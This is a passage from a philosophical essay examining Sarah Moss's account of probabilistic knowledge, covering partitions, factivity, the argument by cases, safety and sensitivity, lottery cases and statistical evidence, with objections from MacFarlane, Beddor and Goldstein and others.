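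He first objects that it allows too many readings. Someone has rolled a fair die, and we haven't seen the result. Crito says that if it landed on a low number (1 to 3), it probably landed on an odd one. If the question is whether the number is low or high, he is right, since two of the three low numbers are odd. But Euthydemus tells him that he doesn't know this, because the number could be 2, which is even. If the question is which face came up, Moss's rule supports Euthydemus, because the answer "2" would lead us to accept that the number is low, but not that it is probably odd. That is a very natural question to ask about a die, so his reply should sound reasonable, but it sounds like sophistry. For the same reason, the rule implies that we should be able to say of a fair die that it might be probable that it landed on 4, and we can't.

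MacFarlane also objects that there is no independent evidence for the partitions. When a sentence leaves something to context, we can usually spell it out. A person who says that everyone is asleep can add that she means everyone in the house. But adding "speaking to the question which of its six sides the die landed on" does not improve the remark about 4.

Moss answered worries of this kind in her 2015 paper, before MacFarlane raised his. She says it is unreasonable to demand rules that predict which partition a context will supply, because nobody has such rules for other context-dependent words either. Her evidence for partitions is that changing the question changes what people can say, as it does with Jill. She also gives an example in which a die is under a blue cup if it landed on 4, 5 or 6, and under a red cup otherwise. Someone looking from one cup to the other can say "either it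 is probably even, or less than four", which would sound bad without the cups.

This is good reason to think the question matters, but it doesn't explain why we can't hear Euthydemus's reading when the question is which face came up. A defender of Moss could explain the remark about 4 by saying that "probable" is too weak, since anyone who learned that the die landed on 4 would be certain of it, but that wouldn't explain why we can't hear Euthydemus's reading.

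Moss says more about the lack of independent evidence, comparing partitions with the unspoken limits on words like "nothing". If you say that there is nothing in the fridge and someone mentions the mustard, it becomes hard to repeat what you said, even though it was a fair thing to say. Conditionals about who is likely to be at a party also become hard to repeat when someone brings up a far-fetched possibility. Someone who hears "Is it likely that Jill will die if she jumps?" can also ask whether the question is about the net or about Jill. And Moss claims that a single sentence about several cases can call for a different partition in each, which is the kind of interaction with quantifiers that MacFarlane finds missing. But MacFarlane is right that, although listeners can ask what a speaker meant, English has no natural way to put the answer into the sentence.

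These objections don't affect the basic account of assertion, which needs only sets of probability spaces. But Moss can't easily give up the partitions, because she also uses them to answer an argument that no credence short of certainty could be true.

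## How a degree of belief could be true

Ordinary speakers talk as though people can know that something is probable. One of Moss's examples is "They saw that it was probably a large tomb." Seeing that something is so is a way of knowing it, so anyone who accepts this sentence seems to accept that people can know something is probable.

Knowledge is also factive, so if someone knows that p, then p. Seeing is factive too, and it sounds contradictory to say "They saw that it was probably a tomb, but it probably wasn't one." So speakers seem to treat "it was probably a tomb" as a claim that can meet whatever standard of truth knowledge requires.

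A contextualist could answer that the report is about what the evidence supported. It can hardly be about chance, since whether the thing was a tomb had been settled long before anyone looked. Even if Moss reads the sentence correctly, it shows only that people speak as if credences could be true, and doesn't explain what their truth would consist in.

### Two readings of factivity

On one understanding of factivity, if someone knows that p at a possible world, then p is true at that world. This is easy to apply to a plain proposition, which is a set of worlds and is true at each world in the set. But the content of "it is 0.6 likely that Jones smokes" is a set of probability spaces, and no world is a member of it.

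Moss thinks the content that Jones is 0.6 likely to smoke can still be true at a world. It is true there if and only if that world is 0.6 likely to be one where Jones smokes. This condition is itself probabilistic, and you accept it when you have credence 0.6 that Jones smokes at that world. MacFarlane finds it plausible that other contents have similar translations, but he worries about the partitions. For example, someone might say "Either the president will be Trump or the president will probably be Clinton" when the partition comes from the question of which party will win. The translation is about a particular world, so its partition would have to come from the question of which party wins *in that world*. Moss would need a rule for getting from the first question to the second.

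The other reading requires only that the inference from "S knows that p" to p is valid. In Moss's framework, this is a relation between two sets of probability spaces. If $K$ is the content of the report and $A$ is the content of p, the inference is valid when

$$K \subseteq A$$

If $K$ contains every space that represents a thinker's opinions, so does $A$. So nobody can believe the report without also believing p.

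For example, take "Smith knows that rain is 0.6 likely". Let $G$ be the set of spaces that include only worlds where Smith has credence 0.6 in rain and has it on good grounds. As a rough approximation, the content of the report is

$$K = G \cap \{p : p(\text{rain}) = 0.6\}$$

This is automatically a subset of $\{p : p(\text{rain}) = 0.6\}$. Moss doubts that anyone can analyse knowledge into parts like this, but factivity would hold for any $K$ inside $A$. None of this refers to chances, frequencies or a fact that corresponds to the number 0.6.

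So the report that Smith knows is not just about Smith. Suppose two of her colleagues agree about everything in her mind and about how she formed her opinion. One also gives rain a probability of 0.6, but the other has seen a later radar image and gives it 0.3. Only the first can say that Smith knows. As MacFarlane points out, you can't credit someone with probabilistic knowledge unless you share the belief, and Moss accepts this.

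### Truth without a special fact

This second reading relies on a deflationary account of truth, which holds that calling a claim true adds nothing of substance to making the claim. "It is true that snow is white" means the same as "snow is white". Moss extends this account to probabilities. In Pavese's summary, for it to be true that rain is likely is just for rain to be likely. Greco says that "it's true that rain is likely" has the same probabilistic content as "rain is likely".

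Greco compares this to a strategy in ethics. Expressivists think that someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude toward stealing, not describing a moral fact. They can still let her say "it's true that stealing is wrong", because this expresses the same attitude. Easwaran likewise describes Moss as securing factivity through a sort of expressivism.

For Moss, to call a credence of 0.6 true is to take the same view yourself, not to point to a further fact that makes it true. The account provides no independent standard, but it still rules some things out. Moss rejects a proposal on which you know a content whenever you believe it and it contains every probability space that represents what you may rationally believe, because this would allow Smith to know that Jones probably drinks while Brown, who has different evidence, knows that Jones probably doesn't. On Moss's own account,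 nobody could coherently say that both of them know, because that would mean giving the same possibility a probability both above and below 0.5.

### The argument by cases

Take Ann, whose credence is 0.5 that her covered coin landed heads. If anyone has probabilistic knowledge, she seems to. A sceptic can argue that she doesn't:

1. The coin landed heads or it landed tails.
2. If it landed heads, it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads, because it certainly did.
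3. If it landed tails, it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads, because it certainly didn't.
4. So it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads.
5. People can know only what is true, so Ann doesn't know that it is 0.5 likely that the coin landed heads.

The argument doesn't depend on the number or on anything special about coins, so if it worked, nobody could know any probability between 0 and 1.

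Moss replies that it confuses being certain of an either-or claim with being certain of one of the options. Ann is certain that the coin landed heads or tails, so her opinions fit the content

$$\{p : p(\text{heads or tails}) = 1\}$$

But to reach step 4, the sceptic needs a stronger first step, that either heads is certain or tails is certain:

$$\{p : p(\text{heads}) = 1\} \cup \{p : p(\text{tails}) = 1\}$$

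Ann's probability space gives each outcome 0.5, so it is in the first set but not the second. Steps 2 and 3 describe what she should think after she adds information about how the coin landed, and she hasn't added any.

MacFarlane agrees with this diagnosis and compares the argument to a puzzle about miners. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. You don't know which shaft they are in, and you can block only one. You save all ten if you block the right shaft, none if you block the wrong one, and nine if you block neither. It seems that if they are in shaft A you ought to block A, and if they are in shaft B you ought to block B. But it doesn't follow that you ought to block one of the shafts, because given what you know, you should block neither. What we can say with "ought", as with "likely", depends on our information.

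Moss can also make the point with her partitions. If the question throughout is how the coin landed, step 4 follows on one reading, but then it means only that either answer would lead Ann to stop thinking that heads is 0.5 likely. She can agree with that and keep her credence. Step 4 conflicts with her credence only if it describes her present information, and on that reading it doesn't follow.

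*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* tries to repair the argument. One attempt assumes that heads is 0.5 likely and that the coin landed heads or tails. Then either heads is 0.5 likely and the coin landed heads, or heads is 0.5 likely and the coin landed tails. Neither combination is possible on Moss's view, so it would follow that heads is not 0.5 likely. Moss has an answer to this too. On her theory, "or" can join either plain propositions or probabilistic contents, and its meaning changes partway through the argument.

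Another version avoids "or" by using a proof by cases. Suppose the coin landed heads. Then, by step 2, it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads. Now suppose it landed tails. By step 3, the same conclusion follows. These are the only two cases, so it is not 0.5 likely that the coin landed heads. Moss can't reinterpret "or" in this proof because none of its sentences contains the word.

The critical note describes two possible ways out for Moss. She could say that "the coin landed heads" expresses a plain proposition when we suppose it and a probabilistic content when it appears in step 2. Then the supposition and step 2 would not combine to give the conclusion. But she explicitly rejects theories on which sentences can have either kind of content. She could instead say that supposing the coin landed heads means supposing a probabilistic content, that it *certainly* landed heads. The two cases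 then leave out everyone who is unsure, including Ann. According to the note, Moss has to take the second way out, but it is unattractive because it turns step 2 into the truism that if heads is certain then it is not 0.5 likely.

This drawback seems acceptable. Anyone who accepts steps 2 and 3 will also accept that if the coin landed heads, it is certain how it landed, and the same if it landed tails. Proof by cases would then show that it is certain how the coin landed, although nobody has looked. So Moss has a good reason to distrust proof by cases for claims about what is likely or certain. She has more difficulty treating step 2 as a truism, given what she says about probable things that don't happen.

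### Probable things that don't happen

Moss says that if Bond is not in London, the content that he is probably in London is false. A criminal with limited information may be justified in believing it, but his belief isn't true, even for him. In her replies to Edgington and others, Moss imagines that Jones says it will probably rain tomorrow, Smith says it probably won't, and it stays dry. She holds that in one important sense Smith was right and Jones was wrong, even if Jones's credence was exactly what her evidence supported and matched the chance of rain. In Moss's words, "If something is false, then it is not probable", so nobody ever knew that it was probable.

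Suppose that Lucy has one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. She believes that she will probably lose, and then she wins. According to Moss, those of us who know the result have to say that it was not the case that Lucy would probably lose, so she never knew that she probably would. The formal reason is that the content of "Lucy won" includes only probability spaces in which she wins in every world, so none of them gives losing a probability above 0.5.

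Moss denies that we can infer from "what is false is not probable" that whatever is probable is true. "Lucy won" implies that she didn't probably lose. But "Lucy probably lost" implies only that it is not certain that she won. It doesn't imply that she lost, because many probability spaces leave both outcomes open.

Claims about exact probabilities fare worst. Someone who knows whether it rained gives rain a probability of 0 or 1, so she will judge earlier claims like this:

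| Earlier claim | If it stayed dry | If it rained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain is more than 0.5 likely | False | True |
| Rain is less than 0.5 likely | True | False |
| Rain is at most 0.1 likely | True | False |
| Rain is exactly 0.25 likely | False | False |

A person who knew how everything turned out would therefore deny that anyone had ever known an exact probability between 0 and 1. Readers are in this position with Ann because they know her coin landed tails. Her credence of 0.5 in heads looked exactly right, but no one who knows the result can say, in Moss's sense, that she knew heads was 0.5 likely, though Ann can say so until she looks at the coin.

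*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* objects that being right about rain comes in degrees. Suppose Smith's credence in rain was 0.25, Brown's was 0.1, and it stayed dry. Brown did better than Smith, but both of their exact claims are false. The paper gives this as another reason to grade such claims for accuracy.

Moss can recover part of the ranking. Brown believes that rain is at most 0.1 likely, which turns out to be true, and Smith doesn't believe this. More generally, if it stays dry, Brown accepts every true upper limit that Smith accepts, and some that Smith doesn't. In this sense Brown believes more of the truth, but counting truths this way doesn't measure how much better Brown did.

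The more serious difficulty is that "Lucy knew she would probably lose, but she won anyway" sounds normal. People sometimes use "know" loosely for beliefs that turned out false, as in "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers", but they usually back down when asked whether anyone really knew this. If you ask whether Lucy really knew that she would probably lose, the natural answer is yes, because the odds against her were a million to one.

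Moss could say that in this sentence "probably" describes the evidence Lucy had at the time. She already allows that "might" has readings like this. But then the tomb sentence could have the same reading, and it would no longer support her view that people know probabilistic contents.

The lottery also raises a problem before the draw. We know that someone will win, and on Moss's view the winner doesn't know that she will probably lose. But we want to say that each ticket holder we can name does know this, and all the ticket holders have the same kind of evidence. Greco explains that Moss wants both "each ticket is a probable loser" and "the winning ticket is not a probable loser" to be true, which is possible only if context affects the two sentences differently. He thinks this flexibility is attractive but creates a problem for what she says about statistical evidence.

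### The person who is about to look

MacFarlane thinks another problem remains even if Moss can answer the argument by cases. Suppose Ann is about to lift her hand and look at the coin. She can foresee that she will become certain of heads or tails, and either way will stop believing that heads is 0.5 likely. We would normally say that she is about to learn something. But if Ann says now that she will come to know that heads is not 0.5 likely, factivity commits her to saying that it is already not 0.5 likely. Since she now believes that heads is 0.5 likely, she must expect looking to give her a false belief. After looking, she will say that her earlier belief was false.

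Moss could tell Ann to consider each outcome separately. If the coin landed heads, she will come to know that heads is certain, and if it landed tails, she will come to know that tails is certain. Ann can accept both conditionals now. She has to reject only the general statement that she will come to know that heads is not 0.5 likely. She can also see that her method of finding out is reliable, because she will become certain of heads only if the coin landed heads.

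This reply is less convincing when someone gets only part of the answer. Suppose Ann has credence 0.5 in rain, and her friend Ben is about to read a forecast that will leave him with a credence of either 0.8 or 0.2. Ann's credence matches neither number, so for now she must regard whatever Ben ends up believing about the probability of rain as false. Yet if she learned his credence, she would adopt it.

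MacFarlane argues that this makes it hard for Ann to see other people's beliefs, or her own future beliefs, even as justified. A justified belief is formed in a way that could be expected to lead to the truth, but from Ann's point of view the truth depends on her information, and Ben will form his belief from his own. She can say that if the forecast is gloomy then rain is 0.8 likely, so Ben will be right given the forecast he reads. But that is very close to saying that his belief will be true relative to his information, and Moss doesn't want to use relative truth.

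MacFarlane treats the truth of a probabilistic claim as relative to the context of the person assessing it. The belief Ann will have after looking is false as assessed from her present position and true as assessed from her later one, so when she forms it she will be following the rule for believing correctly. He admits that his view faces the same worries, but he thinks relative truth lets him explain what Ann will be doing right.

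### Relative truth and chance

Another worry concerns what a person with probabilistic knowledge has to rule out. Moss discusses the following argument from ignorance. If Smith knows that it is 0.6 likely that Jones smokes, then she knows that it is not certain that Jones doesn't smoke. But she doesn't know this, because for all she can tell, God is certain that Jones doesn't smoke. So she doesn't know that it is 0.6 likely that Jones smokes.

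Moss answers with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A visitor to a zoo can know that an animal is a zebra even if he can't rule out that it is a cleverly disguised mule, because in ordinary circumstances the disguise is not a relevant alternative. Similarly, Smith can usually ignore the possibility that Jones certainly doesn't smoke. But Moss grants that Smith often can't ignore it when she is talking to an expert who knows whether Jones smokes, and sometimes can't when she merely imagines such an expert. In these contexts we can't truly say that Smith knows the probability.

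*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* doubts that the two cases are alike. The zoo visitor has plenty of evidence that the animal is a zebra, and the disguised mule is a remote possibility. But Smith is sure that God is certain one way or the other. She doesn't know which, but she knows that God doesn't share her credence of 0.6. So when she ignores God's opinion, she isn't ignoring a remote possibility.

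Schimmelpfennig (2023), in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, accepts that Moss's deflationary account of factivity works formally. But she argues that the account makes it hard for Moss to answer arguments from ignorance, so probabilistic knowledge becomes rare and unstable at best and impossible at worst. The charge of instability seems fair. It would be strange if a forecaster could lose her knowledge of the probability of rain just by imagining someone who had already seen tomorrow's weather.

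Schimmelpfennig proposes relativist truth conditions for probabilistic claims, centred on objective chance, and holds that they are compatible with the rest of Moss's semantics. On this kind of approach, a credence can be right about the chance of an event whether or not the event happens. If Lucy's chance of losing was very high before the draw, her belief that she would probably lose could be true relative to that time, even though she won. God's knowledge of the result would not make her belief false.

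Ann's coin shows why chance would need to be relative to something. Her credence of 0.5 doesn't match the present chance of heads, so it would have to match an earlier one, such as the chance just before the toss. Whether this could work for most of the probabilities people care about depends on how often a suitable chance exists.

### A model that leaves the standard open

Logicians have a way to check whether factivity is at least coherent for probabilistic contents. They usually model knowledge with Kripke frames, which are sets of possible worlds with arrows from each world to the worlds that the person can't rule out there. To model Moss's view, the arrows can lead from worlds to probability spaces, namely those that represent the person's opinions at each world. We then ask whether someone knows something relative to a probability space $s$, where before we would have asked relative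 to a world. She knows a content $A$ relative to $s$ when:

- $s$ is in $A$, and
- every space that the arrows lead to, from any world that $s$ leaves open, is also in $A$.

The first condition guarantees factivity, and the second makes sure that she believes $A$. Suppose that $s$ gives rain a probability of 0.6, and that Gus has credence 0.9 in rain at every world that $s$ leaves open. He doesn't know that rain is 0.9 likely, because $s$ is not in that content. But he does know that rain is more likely than not, because both $s$ and his own space are in that one. This seems a sensible verdict on someone who is overconfident but has the right general idea. (As they stand, these conditions would also count a lucky guess as knowledge, so a full account would need to add something.)

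The model works whatever $s$ represents. If $s$ is the opinion of the person making the knowledge report, we get Moss's result that you can credit people with knowledge only of probabilities you accept yourself. If $s$ gives the relevant chances or evidential probabilities, Gus's belief has to match those. If $s$ gives probability 1 to what actually happened, he can never know an exact probability between 0 and 1. So probabilistic knowledge can be factive without logical mistake, and the disagreement is over which space, if any, sets the standard.

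Moss has a fallback for anyone who thinks knowledge requires truth in a stronger sense than she can offer. They can deny that credences are ever knowledge and still accept that some have a status just like it, which we could call quasi-knowledge. This would preserve the contrast between the forecaster who studied the pressure charts and the one who had a dream, and it could support rules about when to assert a probability or act on it. The tomb sentence would need a different explanation, since it contains the ordinary word "saw".

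If quasi-knowledge is factive in the way Moss describes, then Lucy didn't have it either, and Ann still has to expect that looking at the coin will mislead her. If it requires only a well-supported credence that isn't a matter of luck, Lucy could have had it. But then Smith could quasi-know that Jones probably drinks while Brown quasi-knows that she probably doesn't, the kind of result that led Moss to insist on factivity.

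## Degrees of belief that are right by luck

Dharmottara's thirsty travellers had good reason to believe that there was water ahead, and there was, but they didn't know it. Moss argues that credences can fall short of knowledge in the same way. Her case depends heavily on this, because Bayesians can already criticise a credence for being incoherent, badly supported or inaccurate. If those were the only ways a credence could go wrong, there would be much less reason to call some credences knowledge.

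In one of her cases, a man orders some flies by mail, and a letter from the firm tells him how likely they are to be of a certain species. Suppose the letter puts the probability at 0.8, and he adopts 0.8 as his credence. The assistant who wrote the letter was honest and examined the flies carefully. But the firm also has dishonest assistants, who write "0.8" without looking at the flies. He could easily have got one of their letters, and he would have believed it just as readily.

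His credence is justified, because he has no reason to distrust the firm. It is also right, at least as judged by anyone who has seen the honest assistant's results and knows nothing more about the flies. But he doesn't seem to know that the flies are 0.8 likely to be of that species, because he got an honest letter only by luck.

Moss's other case is about Sue, a participant in a psychology study who has taken a drug that makes her nervous. She doesn't realise that the drug is responsible, reads her nerves as a sign that she is attracted to someone, and concludes that she probably is. Her credence is justified, because nerves often are a sign of attraction. It is also right, because she probably is attracted to that person. But she would have felt just as nervous if she weren't, so she doesn't know that she probably is.

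### Whether a full belief is to blame

A traditional epistemologist might say that the credences in these cases fall short of knowledge only because each rests on a full belief that isn't knowledge. Perhaps the man believes that his letter is honest, which is true only by luck, and perhaps Sue believes that attraction is making her nervous, which is false.

But neither of them needs to have such a belief. The man may never have wondered whether the firm's letters are honest, and Sue may just feel nervous and become more confident. The man's problem can't be a faulty belief about chance either. The flies already belong to one species or another, so he may well realise that the chance is now 0 or 1. He also knows what the letter says and how confident he is. So his credence can be right by luck even if none of his full beliefs about the matter is faulty.

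Beddor and Goldstein's *Mighty Knowledge* discusses at length a similar case from Moss's 2018 book. Alice and her friend Bert take part in a study. Each fills in a detailed survey of romantic questions about the other and later gets a letter giving the probability that they find their friend attractive. Disgruntled lab assistants have been telling nearly everyone that they probably do. Alice's letter happens to come from a diligent assistant, who correctly reports that Alice probably finds Bert attractive.

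Someone could ask what sort of probability Alice fails to know. She knows how confident she is, and would know this even if her letter were fake. She also knows what her evidence supports, because a convincing letter is evidence no matter who wrote it. Beddor and Goldstein reply that people still naturally judge that Alice doesn't know she probably finds Bert attractive, so "probably" must refer to something other than her confidence or her evidence.

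This reply relies on a judgement that seems right. If another lab sent out no fake letters, its participants would be better placed than Alice, even if they had the same credences and equally convincing letters. The best rival explanation is that they know what their survey answers show and Alice doesn't, so she would lack only ordinary knowledge. But again, this explanation works only if Alice has a belief about what the survey shows, and she could have become more confident without one.

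According to some theories of knowledge, this kind of luck is impossible. On one such theory, you know that something might be true whenever nothing you know rules it out, and you know that it is probable whenever your evidence makes it probable. Alice's evidence makes it probable that she finds Bert attractive, so on this theory she knows that she probably does.

Beddor and Goldstein show that the theory has worse consequences for "might". Suppose there is life on Mars. Then nobody knows that there isn't, because people can know only what is true. The theory then implies that everyone knows there might be life on Mars, including people who are certain that there isn't. It also wrongly implies that Hydie, a healthy hypochondriac, knows she might fall ill. She always thinks she might fall ill at any moment, and this time she is right only because someone with a cold has just sneezed near her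 without her noticing.

### Safety and sensitivity

Many epistemologists try to exclude luck with a condition called safety. A belief is safe if you could not easily have held it falsely, which usually means it is true in every nearby possible world where you hold it. A related condition, sensitivity, requires that if the belief had been false, you would not have held it by the method you actually used. This is Robert Nozick's 1981 version, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*.

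Beddor and Goldstein illustrate safety with Russ, who looks at a clock that reads 3:00. It is 3:00, but the clock has stopped. Russ's belief about the time is not safe, because he could easily have looked a minute later and falsely believed that it was 3:00. It isn't sensitive either, since he would still have believed that it was 3:00 if it had been 2:59.

A belief can also be safe without being sensitive. Your belief that you are not a brain in a vat is presumably safe, because you aren't one in any nearby world. But it isn't sensitive, because if you were one, you would still believe that you weren't.

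Moss applies the same conditions, safety and sensitivity, to probabilistic contents. Your belief that rain is likely is safe if you could not easily have held it when rain wasn't likely. It is sensitive if you would not have held it if rain had not been likely. Pavese calls this a deflationary reading of safety. The condition uses "likely" in the ordinary way, without specifying what makes rain likely.

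To apply these conditions to the flies, suppose that the firm has another batch, and that a careful examination would show the flies in it to be only 0.3 likely to be of the species in question. These are some of the things that could easily have happened:

| Situation | Number in the letter | His credence | How likely the flies are to be of the species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual: first batch, honest assistant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
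| Other batch, dishonest assistant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Other batch, honest assistant | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

We test for safety by looking at the rows where his credence is 0.8. In the second row, the flies have a probability of only 0.3 of being of the species. He could therefore easily have been wrong, so his belief is not safe, which is the right result.

To test for sensitivity, we look at the rows where the flies are not 0.8 likely to be of the species and choose the one most like the actual situation. This seems to be the third row, which changes only the batch, while the second row changes the assistant as well. In the third row he gets an honest letter and has a credence of 0.3. So his actual belief is sensitive, although it isn't knowledge. (If dishonest assistants always handled the other batch, it would not be sensitive.)

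The sensitivity test works better in Sue's case, because her belief isn't sensitive. If she had not been likely to be attracted to the man, the drug would still have made her nervous, and she would still have thought she was probably attracted to him. Her belief isn't safe either, since she could easily have taken the drug and met someone she had no interest in.

Safety therefore explains both cases, but it has to be stated carefully. Suppose the dishonest assistants chose their numbers at random and hardly ever wrote "0.8". Then the man could not easily have had a false belief that the probability was 0.8. But he could easily have formed a different false belief about it, and his actual belief still seems lucky. To exclude it from knowledge, we have to consider everything he might have come to believe by trusting a letter from the firm.

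### The world where the coin landed tails

The last column of the table says how likely something is in situations that didn't happen. A sceptic can use this idea to argue that no credence between 0 and 1 is ever safe. Ann's credence that her covered coin landed heads is 0.5, and the argument goes like this:

1. There is a nearby world where Ann has the same credence and the coin landed tails.
2. Her belief is true at that world only if that world is 0.5 likely to be one where the coin landed heads.
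3. That world is certainly not one where the coin landed heads, because it is by definition one where it landed tails.
4. So her belief is false at that world, and therefore it isn't safe.

The second step comes from Moss's own account of when a probabilistic content is true at a world. The argument also works for worlds where the coin landed heads, since each is certain to be a heads-world. So Ann's belief would be false at every nearby world.

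Moss answers that how likely a thing is to have some feature depends on how we describe the thing. Suppose a television presenter named the winning ticket in last night's lottery "Winner", and that this is ticket number 23433, though we don't know it. The ticket is very unlikely to have won when we describe it as ticket 23433, but not at all unlikely to have won when we describe it as Winner.

The same goes for possible worlds. If we describe a world as the one most like ours except that the coin landed tails, it is certainly not a heads-world. But if we describe a world as the one most like ours except that Ann flipped the coin a bit harder, it is 0.5 likely to be a heads-world, because we don't know how the coin landed there. This is so even if it is in fact the world the sceptic described. Ann's belief is true there under the second description, and if we think of all the nearby worlds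 in this way, her belief is safe.

This blocks the argument, but it makes knowledge depend on which descriptions we use. Suppose every assistant at the fly firm were honest. The man would then seem to know that his flies are 0.8 likely to be of the species. But we could still describe a nearby world as one where the flies in his box are of a different species, and under that description his belief would be false. To distinguish the honest firm from the dishonest one, Moss has to exclude descriptions that include the species, while allowing those that include who wrote the letter. She could say that we should describe nearby worlds by how people form their credences, not by how things turn out, which seems sensible but needs a defence.

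MacFarlane also points out that safety is a claim about *every* nearby world, so the descriptions have to affect a general statement. "Every ticket probably lost" sounds true if we think of the tickets by number, but false if we think of them as the winning ticket and the rest. Moss suggests that such statements generalise over ways of thinking about things rather than the things themselves, but according to MacFarlane, she gives no details of how this would work.

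### Crito's lottery ticket

MacFarlane's main objection is that Moss concedes too much to the sceptic. If the safety of Ann's belief depends on the description, a sceptic can take away her knowledge just by drawing attention to a possibility. He imagines Crito saying that his lottery ticket probably lost. Euthydemus replies that Crito doesn't know this, because his ticket could have won as easily as any other, and then it wouldn't have been true that it probably lost. Crito is mystified, because he bought the ticket after imagining a win so vividly that he wanted to play, and he still knew that it would probably lose.

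Moss could answer that Euthydemus has changed the standard for knowledge, as mentioning a disguised mule can do for the visitor to the zoo. But Crito already allowed for the possibility that his ticket won when he said "probably", so hearing about it again gives him no reason to back down. MacFarlane therefore seems right that Moss shouldn't let Euthydemus win the argument in any context.

Moss's idea that knowledge requires being able to rule out the relevant alternatives could itself serve as a condition against luck. In an appendix, Beddor and Goldstein try to make this precise with her partitions. Roughly, someone knows a probabilistic content only if it would still hold after we learned any of the answers to the question under discussion. They test this on Lottie, who has one of a thousand tickets in a fair lottery and believes that she will probably lose. Whether the question is if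 her ticket will win or which ticket will win, one answer is that hers will, and if we learned that, it would no longer be likely that she will lose. So by this condition Lottie doesn't know that she will probably lose, which is what Euthydemus would say.

Beddor and Goldstein note that Moss may instead think of the alternatives as probabilistic contents. This works better because the man with the flies can't rule out that they are only 0.3 likely to be of the species, whereas Lottie can rule out that her ticket is likely to win, since she knows the lottery is fair. Moss would still have to specify which alternatives are relevant. If 0.3 is relevant because the man could easily have got a false letter about the other batch, the theory relies on something very like safety.

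### Doing without safety

MacFarlane advises Moss to give up on safety for probabilistic contents and look for another condition that rules out luck. Safety is about truth at possible worlds, and he thinks it makes no sense for contents that distinguish between states of information. On his theory, the truth of a content can depend on both a world and a state of information. The truth of "rain is likely" can't change if we move to another world and keep the information the same. So any true belief that rain is likely is trivially safe.

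He doesn't think this is a problem. True mathematical beliefs are also trivially safe, because they couldn't have been false, and nobody concludes that there is no mathematical knowledge. Safety was meant to be only one of the requirements for knowledge.

If someone answers a hard sum by rolling dice and happens to get it right, his belief could not have been false, but he doesn't know the answer. A natural explanation is that he could easily have got a wrong answer by the same method. We could similarly require, for a credence to be knowledge, that the person's method could not easily have led to any false belief about the probability.

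This doesn't work if we hold the information fixed. Suppose again that every assistant at the firm is honest. If the man had received the other batch, an honest letter would have led him to a credence of 0.3. But judged by our information about the flies he actually received, the right figure would still be 0.8, so his belief would have been false. His method could therefore easily have led him to a false belief, even though nobody at the firm lies. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because the right answer to a sum is the same in every world, but the right credence has to be able to change with the situation, as it does in the last column of the table.

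Ordinary speech also seems to allow this. Beddor and Goldstein find it natural to say that Alice could easily have held the same belief about Bert when she "hadn't probably found him attractive". The wording is clumsy but makes sense. If "could easily have" changed only the world, not the information, the quoted words would simply mean that she *doesn't* probably find him attractive, which is false. So MacFarlane may be too quick to give up on safety. Knowledge might still require another kind of condition too, such as that credences be accurate through skill.

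### Letting each world set the standard

Beddor and Goldstein's solution is that every possible world determines a body of information of its own. This doesn't have to include everything that is true at the world. A belief is safe if, at each nearby world where you hold it, it is true relative to the information that goes with that world. For the belief that rain is likely, the condition is

$$\text{for every nearby world } v, \text{ if } C_v(\text{rain}) > 0.5, \text{ then } P_v(\text{rain}) > 0.5$$

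where $C_v(\text{rain})$ is your credence in rain at $v$ and $P_v(\text{rain})$ is the probability of rain given the information that goes with $v$. Your credence in rain doesn't need to be safe as a prediction of rain. It can be high at a world where the day stays dry, as long as rain was likely there. This answers the sceptic, because the information that goes with a world where Ann's coin landed tails may leave open how it landed.

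The answer depends on what the information is. Beddor and Goldstein first suggest that $P_v$ is the objective chance at $v$. This works well for Lottie, whose ticket has the same very high chance of losing at every nearby world. She therefore knows that she will probably lose, though she doesn't know that she will lose. The suggestion also explains why Hydie doesn't know that she might fall ill. At a nearby world, nobody sneezed and her chance of falling ill was practically zero, but she would still have believed that she might.

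Past events are harder to handle. For a case like Ann's coin, Beddor and Goldstein let context determine an earlier time at which to measure the chance. But there may be no suitable time for the flies. Before the firm packed the box, the chance that it would contain that species depended on what was in stock, and that chance could have been very different from the 0.8 the assistant reached by examining the flies.

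A case that Moss credits to Daniel Drucker is worse for the chance version. You are about to toss a fair coin when a time traveller tells you it will land heads. With suitable details, you can know that it will land heads, so you can surely know that it probably will. But the chance of heads is still 0.5, so on this version your belief that it will probably land heads isn't even true relative to the actual world's information.

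Beddor and Goldstein therefore prefer to let the conversation determine what information goes with each world. The time traveller's testimony can then be part of it. They also use this version to explain Keith DeRose's example of John, who is having a test that could rule out cancer. His wife might say that they don't know whether John might have cancer, because the results aren't back. In another conversation she might say that they know he might have it, and that this is why he is having the test. Both remarks seem fine, and each can be true if different information is relevant in the two conversations. The second remark is harder to explain on the chance version, because there may be nearby worlds where John has practically no chance of having cancer.

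This flexibility leaves Beddor and Goldstein open to the same objection MacFarlane made to Moss. They explain why Lottie knows she will probably lose partly by the fact that their story doesn't specify which ticket won. In Hydie's case, they say the sneeze is part of the information because they told us about it. So if Euthydemus tells us about a nearby world where Lottie's ticket wins, that should presumably become part of the information too, and then Lottie's belief isn't safe.

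To exclude Euthydemus, they would have to explain why the sneeze counts and the winning number doesn't. They might say that the information includes only what someone could have found out at the time. Hydie could have heard the sneeze, and an honest assistant could have examined the other batch of flies, but nobody could have known the winning number before the draw. Ann's coin is a counterexample, though, because she could find out how it landed just by lifting her hand.

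## Statistical evidence and the choice of reference class

Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, and the organisers later work out that 600 of them climbed the fence without paying. They pick one spectator at random and sue him for the price of a ticket. Nobody saw how he got in, and nobody gave out receipts. The evidence seems to make it 60 percent likely that he climbed the fence, and in a civil case the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. But it seems unjust to make him pay. The organisers could use the same argument against every spectator and win 1,000 cases, even though 400 of the spectators had bought tickets.

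This is a version of L. Jonathan Cohen's "gatecrasher paradox". *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?* (Friedman and Turri 2015) cites work by the psychologist Gary Wells, who notes that courts typically throw out cases that rely on evidence like this. Wells also found that judges and laypeople are usually unwilling to hold someone liable because of it.

Moss's explanation is that the jurors don't know that the man probably climbed the fence. They may be right to be 60 percent confident that he did, but they can't rule out that he is an exception.

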